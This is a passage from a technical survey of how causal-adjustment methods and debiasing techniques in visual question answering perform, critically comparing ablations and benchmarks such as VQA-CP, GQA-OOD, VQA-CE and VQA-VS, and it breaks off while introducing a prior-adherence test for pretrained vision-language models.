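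Since the target was right, the fault must lie in what a network learns from finite data. Always answering "yes" is easy to learn and gets 91% of the annotators' 990 questions right, missing only 90. A network that recognizes clocks would get all 990 right, but training may never produce one. Giving more weight to the 90 exceptions, or collecting more of them, addresses this problem directly, while changing the formula for the target does not.

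Adjustment does matter when the model has less visual information than the annotator had. Suppose the clocks are too small to show up in the model's image features. The better estimate of the probability of "yes" is then the ordinary 91% if the person asking has seen the wall, and the adjusted 10% if a blind person asks about every room.

*High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (2023) gives an example where the two probabilities clearly differ. In its artificial data, *Z* is an image of a random digit, the input *X* is an image of the next digit, and the output *Y* is the two images joined together. In training, a 4 always comes with a 3, but if someone sets *X* to 4 by hand, any digit can appear beside it. The model trained with the back-door formula gave non-consecutive pairs a higher probability than an ordinary model did. In this data, *X* alone does not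 determine *Y* and the confounder is known for every example, whereas in most VQA data the image does determine the answer and nobody has recorded the confounder.

### How a network approximates the sum

Most of the methods below follow the approach that *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) developed for image features. VC R-CNN produces an extra vector for each image region, which a separate VQA model uses alongside its usual features. The network learns these vectors by predicting one object's label from another object in the same photograph, treating the surrounding objects as confounders. Toilets usually appear near sinks, for example, so a network that learns what goes with toilets may give them sink-like features.

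1. Build a dictionary. Nobody can list every common cause, so Wang and colleagues use a fixed table of 80 vectors, one for each object category in their dataset. Each vector is the average of an object detector's features for that category.
2. Move the sum inside the network. The exact formula makes a separate prediction for every dictionary entry and averages the predictions. The network averages the scores before the softmax instead, so it needs only one pass.
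3. Make the scores a sum of two parts, *W*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *W*<sub>2</sub>*g*(*z*), where *x* is the object's features and *g*(*z*) comes from the dictionary. Only the second part then needs averaging.
4. Use attention to give some dictionary entries more weight than others, depending on the example.

The second step can be very inaccurate. In the clock example, suppose the score for "yes" is 5 points above the score for "no" when there is a clock and 5 points below when there is none. Averaging the two predictions gives "yes" a probability of 10.5%, while averaging the scores gives 1.8%.

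The fourth step raises a bigger problem. The back-door formula uses the same weights *P*(*z*) for every example, so with the scores from step 3, the dictionary would add the same vector to every prediction. The bias term of an ordinary layer can already do that. Attention makes the added vector vary, but it does so with weights that depend on the input, which the formula was supposed to replace.

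An ablation by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this interpretation. The table lists the VQA v2 validation accuracy of MCAN, a strong attention model at the time, with different extra features.

| Extra region features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.1 |
| Trained only to recognize objects | 67.2 |
| Also trained to predict neighboring objects, without adjustment | 67.4 |
| Full VC R-CNN | 67.7 |
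| VC R-CNN with counted frequencies and no attention | 67.2 |
| VC R-CNN with a random dictionary | 66.9 |

The version with counted frequencies, which is closest to the formula, did no better than features trained without any adjustment. The random dictionary did worst, so extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. But the full method beat its unadjusted counterpart by only 0.3 points. With UpDn, the difference was 0.7 points (65.4% against 64.7%), out of a total gain of 2.2. None of these scores comes from a test with changed priors.

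The method spread anyway, and a 2022 survey, *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, describes building a set of confounders as common practice. *DeVLBert* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to pretraining a vision-language model, with nouns as the confounders. In 2025, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* still argued that a cross-attention layer can simulate the back-door sum.

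### The front-door formula

There is a second formula for confounders that nobody has recorded. It needs a mediator that passes on the whole effect of the input and that the hidden cause does not influence directly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*, apply it to attention. The input *X* is the image and question, the mediator *Z* is the set of regions that attention selects, and *Y* is the answer:

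*P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> *P*(*z* | *X*) Σ<sub>x′</sub> *P*(*x′*) *P*(*Y* | *z*, *x′*)

The outer sum weights each selection of regions by its probability given the input. For each selection, the inner sum averages the answer's probability over all inputs *x′*, which breaks the link between the selection and the hidden cause.

Their example of a misleading link is the word "man" in captions of photographs with snowboards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the photographs show snowboarding, and that captions mention a man in 90% of these and 50% of the others, whichever region the network selects. An ordinary model learns these two rates. In the formula, the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 for every region, so the result is 70% with or without a snowboard, which is correct because a snowboard has no effect on whether the person is a man.

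The CATT module runs two attention layers side by side and joins their outputs. One layer is ordinary attention over the current example. The other uses the current example to attend to a dictionary that summarizes the training set, made by clustering the features of all training examples.

The approximation departs from the formula in two ways. The weights *P*(*x′*) should be the same for every input, but attention again makes them depend on the current one. The formula also requires the answer when regions from one photograph occur with the rest of another, which the network has to extrapolate because regions always appear with their own photograph in training.

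With CATT, the pretrained model LXMERT scored 73.04% on the VQA v2 test after 624 GPU-hours of pretraining. The heavier model UNITER scored 72.91% after 882 GPU-hours. This is a good result for efficiency, but the test again has ordinary language priors.

Yang and colleagues also claim that a model trained on ordinary probabilities can't learn the true effect from any amount of training data. This is true of confounding in general, but not of questions that the image settles. For those, the ordinary probability is already the right target, and a collection ten times as large would supply 900 photographs without a clock instead of 90. Yang and colleagues show three examples in which LXMERT attended to the right region before pretraining and to the wrong one afterwards. These suggest that more data can make a network's attention worse, but that is a fault of learning and would occur even with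 the right target.

### Is the dictionary the confounder?

In the clock example, the common cause is the photograph, which the model already has. The adjustment also needs the probability that an annotator asks this question about this photograph, and none of the dictionaries in this section contains an estimate of it. Wang and colleagues admit that their objects are at best partial traces of unobserved causes. In image captioning, *Show Deconfound and Tell Image Captioning With Causal Inference* (2022) criticizes an earlier method for treating the whole dataset as the confounder, because a dataset is hard to divide into cases. The choice of confounder differs widely between tasks.

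In visual dialog, a person asks a series of questions about a photograph without seeing it, and the model ranks 100 candidate answers to each. Qi, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog*, describe two changes behind their winning entry in that year's Visual Dialog Challenge. One stops feeding the earlier dialog directly to the part of the model that picks the answer. The other adjusts for a confounder, the hidden preferences of the people who read that dialog and then wrote the questions and answers. Qi and colleagues consider this confounder less important in VQA, where answers are more objective.

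People's preferences are unobserved, so the dictionary's 100 entries are initialized with the features of the 100 most popular answers. Those answers are effects of the preferences, which makes them only an indirect proxy for the confounder. The weights correctly depend on the dialog history, because the history affects the preferences in this causal graph.

The NDCG score is high when a model ranks the answers that people rated as relevant near the top. The table gives the score on the VisDial v1.0 validation set for LF, the simplest of the four models tested.

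| Version | NDCG |
|---|---|
| Original model | 57.21 |
| Without direct access to the dialog history | 61.88 |
| Adjusted with answer frequencies for each question type | 58.97 |
| Trained to reproduce people's relevance ratings | 67.82 |
| Trained to rank answers by those ratings | 72.36 |
| The same ranking loss with the dictionary | 72.65 |
| Dictionary, and no direct access to the history | 73.63 |

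Nearly all of the 15-point gain comes from training on the same kind of human ratings that the metric uses, so it is weak evidence for adjustment. Training the model just to reproduce the ratings, which Qi and colleagues call an improper approximation of their formula, gains 10.6 points. Adding the dictionary to the ranking loss improves the score by only 0.3 points. Without the ratings, the question-type version gains 1.8 points. Qi and colleagues did not test on a split with changed priors.

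**Questions about events in videos.** *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2022) addresses questions such as how a traffic accident could have been prevented. Its model, CMCIR, applies the back-door formula to the words and the front-door formula to the video, with a dictionary of 512 clusters of visual features. For the words, the confounder set consists of the question itself and the phrases that name its subject, action and object, weighted by their frequency in the dataset. Parts of a question cannot be a common cause of the question and its answer, so the sum over this set is better described as a richer encoding of the question.

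CMCIR scored 38.58% on SUTD-TrafficQA, a dataset of traffic videos, compared with 37.05% for the best earlier model. Without its two causal modules, it still scored 37.42%. On another dataset, MSVD-QA, it scored 43.7% against the best earlier model's 39.0%, but its lead shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3 when Liu, Li and Lin gave it the same type of visual features as that model. Removing the causal modules lowered its MSVD-QA score by 1.7 points.

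Liu, Li and Lin test CMCIR on four datasets that all have ordinary test sets, so its higher scores cannot support their conclusion that it avoids misleading correlations.

In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this adjustment to LLaVA, a large model that generates text from images. Such models sometimes describe chairs around a table that stands alone. Hu and colleagues attribute this to objects that often appear together in the training data. They found that the model's internal features for "dining table" are close to those for objects that usually appear with one. Their dictionaries hold an average feature vector for each object category, computed from 5,000 training samples. The model uses cross-attention to read the dictionaries where image features enter the language model and again in its last layer.

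On VQA v2, the gains ranged from 0.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 (75.1% to 75.3%) to 2.3 points for an older 13-billion-parameter version (68.1% to 70.4%). The test for hallucination was POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture. Its adversarial version asks about absent objects that usually accompany the ones present, so it should benefit most if the method removes the effect of co-occurrence, but it benefited least.

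| Model | Gain on random objects | Gain on adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.34 |

Hu and colleagues also doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in pretraining for the older LLaVA versions, so the causal modules are not the only difference from the baseline. The main results include no comparison with a random dictionary and no VQA split with changed priors.

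### Tests with changed priors

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention*, tested on VQA-CP v2. They treat the frequent pairing of a question's opening with a key word as the confounder. For example, questions that pair "What color" with "plate" usually have the answer "white". They state the back-door formula but do not compute it or build a dictionary. Their method, CIBi, replaces either the opening or the key word with a synonym and trains the model to represent the two versions of the question similarly. It also adds a question-only branch, similar to RUBi's, that receives questions with some words masked.

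CIBi raised RUBi from 47.11% to 49.62% on VQA-CP v2 and Learned-Mixin with CSS from 58.95% to 59.58%. With RUBi, either half of the method alone added 1.3 to 1.5 points overall and changed accuracy on "other" questions by no more than 0.3 points. The synonym half represents the back-door formula, so the adjustment contributes little on questions where guessing is hard. CF-VQA gained 2.6 points overall, but its accuracy fell by 1.3 points on "other" questions and rose by 20 on number questions. As with PW-VQA, there are no held-out scores to show whether the model counts better.

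The most recent test, *Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), is in medicine. It treats frequent medical terms and recurring visual patterns as confounders. One dictionary holds the encoded terms, and the other holds 64 clusters of image-region features, which the model updates during training. Xu and colleagues present the attention weights as estimates of the overall frequencies *P*(*z*), although the weights change with every image and question.

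For confounders outside the dictionaries, they add an instrumental variable, a variable that influences the input but has no other connection to the answer. In a drug trial, a lottery that determines who is offered the drug can serve as one. Here the network computes the instrument from the same images and questions, and a training loss keeps it independent of a "confounder" that the network also computes. The loss cannot guarantee that the instrument is independent of a real hidden cause, such as a hospital's habits in recording diagnoses.

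The ablations use three medical datasets with ordinary tests.

| Version | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 78.3 | 83.0 | 59.9 |
| Dictionaries only | 80.9 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Instrument only | 81.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 |
| Both | 82.5 | 88.6 | 66.4 |
| Random dictionaries | 76.5 | 83.6 | 59.4 |

The dictionaries alone add 2.6 to 4.0 points, and random ones leave the model near or below the baseline, so here too the content matters. But the dictionaries contain medical terms encoded by a model pretrained on biomedical literature, which could help answer medical questions even without confounding. Random vectors may also hurt the model, since it scored lower with random dictionaries than with the instrument alone. A fairer control would be a dictionary of the same size, with terms encoded the same way but chosen for some reason other than their frequency.

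Xu and colleagues also report results on SLAKE-CP, a re-split of SLAKE in the manner of VQA-CP. Their full model scored 52.9%, against 49.2% for DeCoCT, the best earlier method, with a spread of about 0.6 points for each. This is the clearest gain on shifted data among the dictionary methods, though the model still scored almost 36 points lower than on ordinary SLAKE. The SLAKE-CP comparison does not include versions of the model without the dictionaries or the instrument, or the plain pretrained encoder it starts from, so the 3.7-point gain could come from the dictionaries, the instrument or the encoder.

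## Testing on naturally rare answers

VQA-CP strengthens the priors in its training data and reverses them in its test data. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers built three tests, GQA-OOD, VQA-CE and VQA-VS, that keep the training data in its natural proportions. When debiasing methods from the VQA-CP literature were tried on these tests, hardly any of their gains reappeared on any of the three.

### GQA-OOD: rare answers within a group

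*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* introduces GQA-OOD, which is based on the GQA dataset. A program generated GQA's questions from detailed descriptions of photographs. Models train on GQA's usual training set, and GQA-OOD changes only the validation and test sets, in three steps.

1. Group the questions by what they ask and about which object. GQA's annotations supply these "local groups", such as the color of bags or the objects on walls. The validation set has about 37,000 of them.
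2. Keep the groups with uneven answers. The measure is entropy divided by its largest possible value, −(1/log *d*) Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>, where *d* is the number of different answers in the group and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of each. It equals 1 when all answers are equally common, and a group stays only if it is below 0.9.
3. Within each remaining group, call an answer a tail answer if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer. The others are head answers.

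Here is an invented group of 100 questions about the color of roses.

| Answer | Questions | Part |
|---|---|---|
| red | 60 | head |
| pink | 15 | tail |
| white | 12 | tail |
| yellow | 8 | tail |
| blue | 5 | tail |

The entropy is 1.20 and the maximum for five answers is log 5, or 1.61, so the normalized entropy is 0.74 and the group stays. With counts of 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16, the normalized entropy would be 0.99 and the group would drop out. The average answer occurs 20 times and the limit for rare answers is 1.2 times that, or 24, so only "red" is a head answer. Lowering the factor makes the test stricter. At 0.5, the limit is 10 and only "yellow" and "blue" count as rare.

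The resulting validation set has 51,045 questions, 17,163 of them in the tail. The test set is much smaller, with 1,733 head and 1,063 tail questions. Both sets have the same kind of shift, so researchers can tune on the validation set.

The paper checked that tail accuracy detects a prior by training UpDn twice, once on GQA's balanced training set and once on the raw data, which has stronger priors. Ordinary accuracy was similar, at 60.7% with the balanced set and 59.8% with the raw data. Tail accuracy fell from 45.4% with the balanced set to 41.9% with the raw data, and from 24.6% to 18.3% under the strictest definition of rare.

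The next table gives each method's scores on the GQA-OOD test set and on VQA-CP v2. RUBi and Learned-Mixin both use a bias model to reduce what the main model learns from questions that can be answered from their wording alone.

| Model | GQA-OOD, head | GQA-OOD, tail | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind network | 34.8 | 24.0 | 22.1 |
| UpDn | 49.1 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| UpDn, RUBi | 40.8 | 35.7 | 44.2 |
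| UpDn, RUBi with its branch kept for testing | 49.4 | 42.1 | 47.6 |
| UpDn, product of experts | 34.5 | 30.8 | 39.9 |
| UpDn, Learned-Mixin | 35.9 | 32.2 | 52.0 |

RUBi lowered accuracy on rare answers by 6.4 points and Learned-Mixin by 9.9, far more than the variation between training runs (0.9 to 2.3 points). Learned-Mixin had the highest score on VQA-CP, yet on frequent answers in GQA-OOD it did about as well as a network given no image. RUBi did better with its question-only branch kept during testing, even on rare answers, where the branch was expected to reduce accuracy.

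Two differences in setup weaken the evidence against Learned-Mixin. The GQA version has no entropy penalty, because the penalty made it worse there, while the 52.0% on VQA-CP is a score with the penalty. The bias model also predicts from 65 question types on VQA-CP, but on GQA it predicts from the local groups, and the training data has over 130,000 of them. Many of these groups must be tiny. If all the training questions in a group have the same answer, the bias model gives that answer a probability of 1, and the main model learns almost nothing from those questions. This probably explains part of Learned-Mixin's loss in accuracy, but not RUBi's, because RUBi's branch takes the question itself as input.

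When the paper varied the definition of rare, the debiased models lost accuracy mainly on the more common answers, while their accuracy on the rarest answers stayed almost unchanged. The methods weakened the prior but did not make the models better at recognizing what was in the picture.

### A model with perfect object labels

The same experiment included a small transformer that receives the annotators' own list of objects, attributes and relations instead of an object detector's features. Its accuracy was nearly the same for rare and common answers, while the ordinary models were about 30 points less accurate on the rarest answers than overall. LXMERT, the best ordinary model, gave a common (head) answer to 25% of the questions whose correct answer was rare (tail), and to 42% under a stricter definition of rare.

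This suggests that much of the reliance on priors comes from poor vision. A model that can't tell whether a rose is pink or red is more likely to be right if it guesses red. It also suggests that rare answers are not much harder in themselves, so inherent difficulty probably doesn't explain low tail scores. But a program generated GQA's questions and answers from those same object descriptions, so this model was given the exact source of each answer. Questions written by people would need knowledge that no such list contains, and the flat curve may not carry over to them.

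### VQA-CE: questions that simple rules get wrong

Shortcuts can come from the image as well as the question's wording. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses a program to search the VQA v2 training set for rules that combine question words with objects in the image.

1. Turn every training example into a set of tokens: the words of the question, the names of the objects that a detector finds in the image, and the answer.
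2. Find the combinations that occur in at least about eight examples.
3. Take the answer out of each combination to make a rule. "What", "sport" and a racket in the image, for instance, give "tennis".
4. Drop every rule that is right less than 30% of the time. If two rules have the same conditions but different answers, keep the more reliable one. Drop a longer rule if a shorter one gives the same answer more reliably.

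About 1.12 million rules remain. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the rest, roughly 90%, use both. The tennis rule applies to 667 training examples and is right for 98% of them. It is also right for 288 of the 291 validation questions it applies to. One of the three exceptions is the question "What sport field is in the background?" about a picture with a racket in it, where the answer is soccer.

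The rules then divide the 214,354 validation questions of VQA v2 into three groups. For 147,681 "easy" questions, at least one matching rule gives the right answer. For 63,298 counterexamples, every matching rule gives a wrong answer. The remaining 3,375 questions match no rule, and the test excludes them.

UpDn scored 76.69% on the easy questions and 33.91% on the counterexamples. This gap overstates its use of shortcuts, because most yes/no questions are in the easy set, while questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why" are mostly counterexamples. Some questions are counterexamples only because the detector made a mistake, such as labeling a scooter a skateboard. The test is more informative for comparing models. BLOCK, which combines image and question in a more elaborate way, beat UpDn by 0.37 points on the whole validation set but scored a point lower on the counterexamples, so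 its lead came from questions that the rules can answer.

Dancette and colleagues also looked for rules that models seem to follow. One rule gives the answer "skateboarding" when the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the image contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong for four. UpDn and a pretrained model, ViLBERT, both answered "skateboarding" to all 31. The blind network never did, and mostly answered "baseball". This is one of the most striking examples from a very long list, but it shows a fault that a blind model can't reveal, because the shortcut depends on the image.

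VQA-CP does not remove such shortcuts either. A classifier that combines the rules by voting scored about 22% on the VQA-CP test set, compared with 8.76% for the program that uses only the question type.

All the debiasing methods in the next table use UpDn as the base and were trained on ordinary VQA v2 data. The figures are changes in points relative to plain UpDn. The last column compares each method's published VQA-CP v2 score with UpDn's 39.74%.

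| Method | Counterexamples | Easy questions | VQA-CP v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | −1.66 | −1.66 | +4.49 |
| All-zero regularizer | −0.65 | −0.51 | +8.76 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | +0.35 | −3.57 | +12.31 |
| Learned-Mixin with CSS | +0.45 | −14.61 | +19.21 |
| RandImg | +0.50 | −0.48 | +15.63 |
| Learning from Failure | +0.36 | −0.09 | −0.25 |

The all-zero regularizer trains the model to score every answer at zero, and RandImg penalizes the right answer when the question is paired with a random image. CSS adds training examples with the key object or word deleted. All the methods except Learning from Failure gained about 4 to 19 points on VQA-CP, but none of the six gained more than half a point on the counterexamples.

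Even a half-point gain is doubtful, since each method has only one score here. When Dancette and colleagues replaced the detector's labels with human ones, the gain of Learned-Mixin with CSS became a loss of 0.50. On VQA v1, RandImg's gain became a loss of 0.62. Only Learning from Failure improved scores on the counterexamples in all three versions without a real loss elsewhere. It trains a second network to exaggerate whatever is easy to learn and gives more weight to the examples this network gets wrong. It was not designed for VQA-CP and gained nothing there.

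The 14.61-point loss for CSS may be overstated, because this version reached 53.55% on VQA v2, while Chen and colleagues, who developed CSS, reported 59.91% for the same combination.

### VQA-VS: nine kinds of shortcut

Si and colleagues applied the GQA-OOD method to VQA v2 with nine groupings. They merged the training and validation sets and divided them at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing. This keeps the natural shares of answers, but models have to be trained on this particular 70%, because the usual VQA v2 training set contains many of the test questions.

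Si and colleagues grouped the questions separately by question type, key word, key object, and combinations of these. The key word is the one with the strongest statistical link to the right answer. Suppose that in 100,000 questions "banana" occurs 1,000 times and the answer "yellow" 2,000 times. By chance they would appear together 20 times, so if they appear together 500 times, the strength of the link is log(500/20), or 3.2. The key object is chosen in the same way from the 81 kinds of object in the image annotations. Si and colleagues then kept the uneven groups and their tail answers, using the same limits of 0.9 and 1.2.

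Because the answer helps determine the key word, a question with an unusual answer may get a different key word from similar questions and land in a group where its answer isn't rare. The nine test sets also overlap. For example, 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the object set.

The next table gives UpDn's accuracy on each set and the change in points with each of three debiasing methods, averaged over four seeds. The second version of Learned-Mixin uses a question-only network as its bias model instead of answer counts for each question type. SSL trains on mismatched image-question pairs.

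| Rare answers for the same ... | UpDn | Learned-Mixin with penalty | Learned-Mixin, question-only network | SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 32.43 | +0.93 | −1.01 | −1.02 |
| Key word | 45.10 | −1.13 | +0.13 | −1.13 |
| Two key words | 56.06 | −1.30 | +0.51 | −1.32 |
| Question type and key word | 55.29 | −2.06 | +0.81 | −1.48 |
| Object | 33.39 | +0.33 | −1.20 | −0.94 |
| Two objects | 41.31 | +0.08 | −1.35 | −0.90 |
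| Question type and object | 46.45 | −0.30 | −1.08 | −0.92 |
| Key word and object | 54.29 | −3.15 | +0.10 | −1.40 |
| All three | 56.92 | −1.95 | +0.45 | −1.50 |
| Ordinary test | 65.20 | −8.31 | −1.19 | −0.39 |
| VQA-CP v2 test | 41.57 | +10.44 | +5.55 | +16.02 |

Each version of Learned-Mixin helps a little on the shortcut that its bias model captures. With question types as the bias, it gains 0.93 points on the question-type set and loses on every set that involves a key word. With the question-only network, the pattern roughly reverses. No method improves results on all nine sets, and SSL, which gains the most on VQA-CP, does worse than plain UpDn on every one.

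The pretrained LXMERT beat all the UpDn versions on every set, averaging 53.70% against 46.80% for plain UpDn. Si and colleagues reasonably credit its better representations of images and text, but LXMERT was also 7.0 points better than plain UpDn on the ordinary test. Its score fell 18.5 points from the ordinary test to the average of the nine sets, and UpDn's fell 18.4, so the two lost about as much when answers were rare.

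Si and colleagues also varied the share of training questions with head answers while keeping the training set the same size. As that share grew, accuracy on tail answers fell steeply, and accuracy on head answers stopped improving once head questions made up about 30% of the data. Anyone choosing the training data can therefore reduce the share of head questions considerably before accuracy on them suffers.

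### Shortcuts in the rest of the question

Most debiasing methods target the question type. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, tested whether the other words in the question matter too. They trained six models on complete questions and tested them with only the opening ("what color is") or only the rest ("the flower"). All but the blind model also received the image.

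| Model | VQA-CP v2, opening | VQA-CP v2, rest | VQA v2, opening | VQA v2, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind network | 15.22 | 16.85 | 31.73 | 25.90 |
| UpDn | 21.70 | 28.75 | 40.78 | 37.32 |
| LXMERT | 21.05 | 36.77 | 40.24 | 42.23 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the rest of the question contributes more bias than the opening, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. On VQA-CP the opening points to the wrong answers by design, so a model given only the opening must do badly. On ordinary data, the blind network does better with the opening than with the rest. A model that sees a picture and the words "the flower" may also answer correctly by looking at the flower. Still, a blind network that scores 25.90% on VQA v2 from the rest of the question alone has clearly learned regularities that the question type doesn't capture.

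In their second experiment, they trained LXMERT on questions with the opening moved to the end, as in "the flower what color is?", and tested it on normal questions. Its VQA-CP score rose from 43.29% to 53.66%, mostly because yes/no accuracy rose from 46.37% to 75.21%. Changing the word order raised the score as much as several published debiasing methods do, which is another reason for caution about VQA-CP.

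### Should these methods answer only for the shift they were built for?

A defender of the VQA-CP methods could object that this is the wrong test. RUBi and its successors are meant for training data with a strong prior that doesn't hold when the model is used. VQA v2 has balanced yes/no answers and GQA has a smoothed training set, so there is less of a prior to remove, and a method with nothing to correct can only do harm. Some real data does resemble VQA-CP, such as the question about abnormalities in the medical dataset SLAKE.

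I think this objection is half right, and it's the reason VQA-CP still has a use.

If a tester knows that a particular prior will reverse, a method that corrects for that reversal is useful, and a test on natural proportions gives little information about that method's usefulness.

The other half fails on the question-type set of VQA-VS, which contains the same kind of questions as VQA-CP, uses the same 65 question types, and scores only answers that are rare for the type. A method that overcame the prior by using the image should gain there. Learned-Mixin gained 0.93 points. RUBi lowered the accuracy of its base model, S-MRL, from 27.33% to 21.79%, although it had raised it by almost 11 points on VQA-CP.

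LPF, a 2021 method, gives less weight to examples that a question-only branch already gets right, and a setting controls how much less. The table gives Si and colleagues' results for UpDn.

| Test | UpDn | LPF, weak | LPF, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 41.57 | 52.07 | 55.67 |
| Question-type set | 32.43 | 29.92 | 28.51 |
| Average of the nine sets | 46.80 | 45.03 | 43.31 |
| Ordinary test | 65.20 | 62.73 | 54.72 |

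As the setting rises, only the VQA-CP score improves, likely because guessing the opposite answer gains little on the tests of rare answers. Questions with two possible answers are easy to balance, so few of them are in the GQA-OOD tail, and most of those in VQA-CE are in the easy set.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, gave the methods a fairer chance by supplying labels for the bias. They trained UpDn on GQA with seven methods and averaged the head and tail accuracy, which was 44.8% for plain UpDn. The labels helped only when they divided the training questions into two groups, those with head answers and those with tail answers. The best method then reached 47.2%, while RUBi reached 44.1%. With 115 groups for the general kind of question, RUBi fell to 5.6%, and with the 133,328 local groups it reached 22.6%. Every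 method that relied on labels did worse than plain UpDn in both of these cases. These are single runs with settings tuned on a tenth of the data, so the extreme failures may partly reflect poor tuning.

Users also rarely know which way the answers will shift. According to *RMLVQA* (2023), losses that adjust each answer's score by its frequency do well on shifted data but lose accuracy on ordinary data. To address this, RMLVQA combines the debiased prediction with the biased component's prediction at test time. A high score on VQA-CP alone is therefore evidence only that a method helps when the usual answers for each question type reverse.

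### Which test to use

| Test | What it isolates | Training required | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | A strong training prior for each question type that fails in the test | On its own training set | Other shortcuts; no validation set |
| GQA-OOD | Rare answers to the same question about the same kind of object | On GQA | Generated questions; only 1,063 tail questions in the test |
| VQA-CE | Questions that rules about words and objects get wrong | None beyond VQA v2 | Detector errors; mixes shortcuts with difficulty |
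| VQA-VS | Rare answers under nine separate groupings | On its own 70% of VQA v2 | Overlapping sets; only 81 kinds of object |

VQA-CE takes the least work for a model already trained on VQA v2, since the tester only has to score its validation answers in two parts. GQA-OOD is useful for measuring how accuracy changes as answers become rarer, or for testers who need a shifted validation set. VQA-VS is best for comparing training methods, because it shows which shortcut a method affects and how much accuracy the same model loses on ordinary questions. VQA-CP remains the test for training on heavily skewed data, provided the tester also reports accuracy on held-out training questions.

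On all of these benchmarks, a tail or counterexample score should be reported with the matching head, easy or ordinary score, because a method can raise its tail or counterexample score by favoring rare answers, just as it can on VQA-CP.

One result shows why the training requirement matters. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, on the VQA v2 training set. It scored 86.29% on the VQA v2 validation set and 71.73% on the VQA-CE counterexamples. The gap of 15 points is half of UpDn's, so a modern model still loses accuracy on counterexamples, but much less. The 71.73% may be slightly high, because Huang and colleagues chose the model by its score on the validation set, which includes the counterexamples.

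The same model scored 86.21% on the VQA-CP test set, almost exactly its ordinary score. This doesn't measure its reliance on language priors, because the test reverses the priors in the skewed VQA-CP training data, and the model never trained on that data. Many of the test questions also come from the VQA v2 training set, which was part of this model's training data.

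## Testing pretrained vision-language models

VQA-CP works as a test because its builders control which answers a model sees with each question wording during training. They lose that control when the model is already trained. A vision-language model is a large pretrained model that takes images and text and generates free text. Its pretraining data mention yellow bananas many times, so moving the answer "yellow" to one side of a VQA split does not remove that knowledge. The model has probably also trained on VQA v2, as PaliGemma had, and VQA-CP only rearranges the questions in that dataset.

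Fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model on the skewed VQA-CP training set shows how easily the model learns a new prior, but reveals little about the priors it already had.

### Pretrained transformers on VQA-CP in 2022

In 2022, when models were pretrained on less data, VQA-CP still revealed most of their reliance on language priors. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues compared VQA v2 and VQA-CP scores for ViLBERT (2019) and ALBEF (2021), two transformers pretrained on 3 to 14 million captioned images. They tested ALBEF both as a classifier over a fixed list of answers and as a model that generates its answer.

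| Model | Captioned images in pretraining | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, classifier | none | 64.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| ALBEF, classifier | 14 million | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| ALBEF, writes answers | none | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| ALBEF, writes answers | 4 million | 71.0 | 49.2 | 21.8 |
| ALBEF, writes answers | 14 million | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |
| CF-VQA, no pretraining | none | 63.5 | 53.6 | 9.9 |

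ViLBERT lost about 24 points. (The paper prints CF-VQA's two scores in each other's columns. Only the order shown here gives a fall, and 53.6% matches the VQA-CP score that Niu and colleagues published.)

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues concluded that building knowledge of the bias into a method helps more than using a transformer or more pretraining data. The size of the drop in accuracy from VQA v2 to VQA-CP is weak support for this, because CF-VQA gets much of its VQA-CP score from yes/no questions, where favoring rare answers raises accuracy. The best ALBEF model, with no debiasing, came within four points of CF-VQA on VQA-CP and beat it by almost nine on VQA v2. Pretraining on 4 million images added 12.6 points to the VQA-CP score of the ALBEF version that generates answers. These results don't carry over to current models, which learn from far more data.

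### Asking each question without the image

The tester no longer controls the prior and so has to find out what it is. Asking the model a question without an image reveals the answer that model expects. The tester then shows it an image that contradicts the expected answer and checks whether the answer changes.

1. Write a question with a few answer options and no hint that anything is unusual. "What is unusual about this rose?" gives the game away.
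2. Ask the model the question with no image and tell it to guess. Record the answer as *a*<sub>B</sub> (B for "blank").
3. Ask it again, in exactly the same words, with an image in which the right answer *a*\* is an unusual one. Record the answer as *a*<sub>V</sub>.
4. Drop the questions where *a*<sub>B</sub> is already right, since the image does not contradict the prior there.
5. Count how often *a*<sub>V</sub> is the same as *a*<sub>B</sub> in the rest.

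This is the protocol that Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, used for ViSiP-Bench, published in October 2026. They call the result of step 5 the Prior Adherence Rate:

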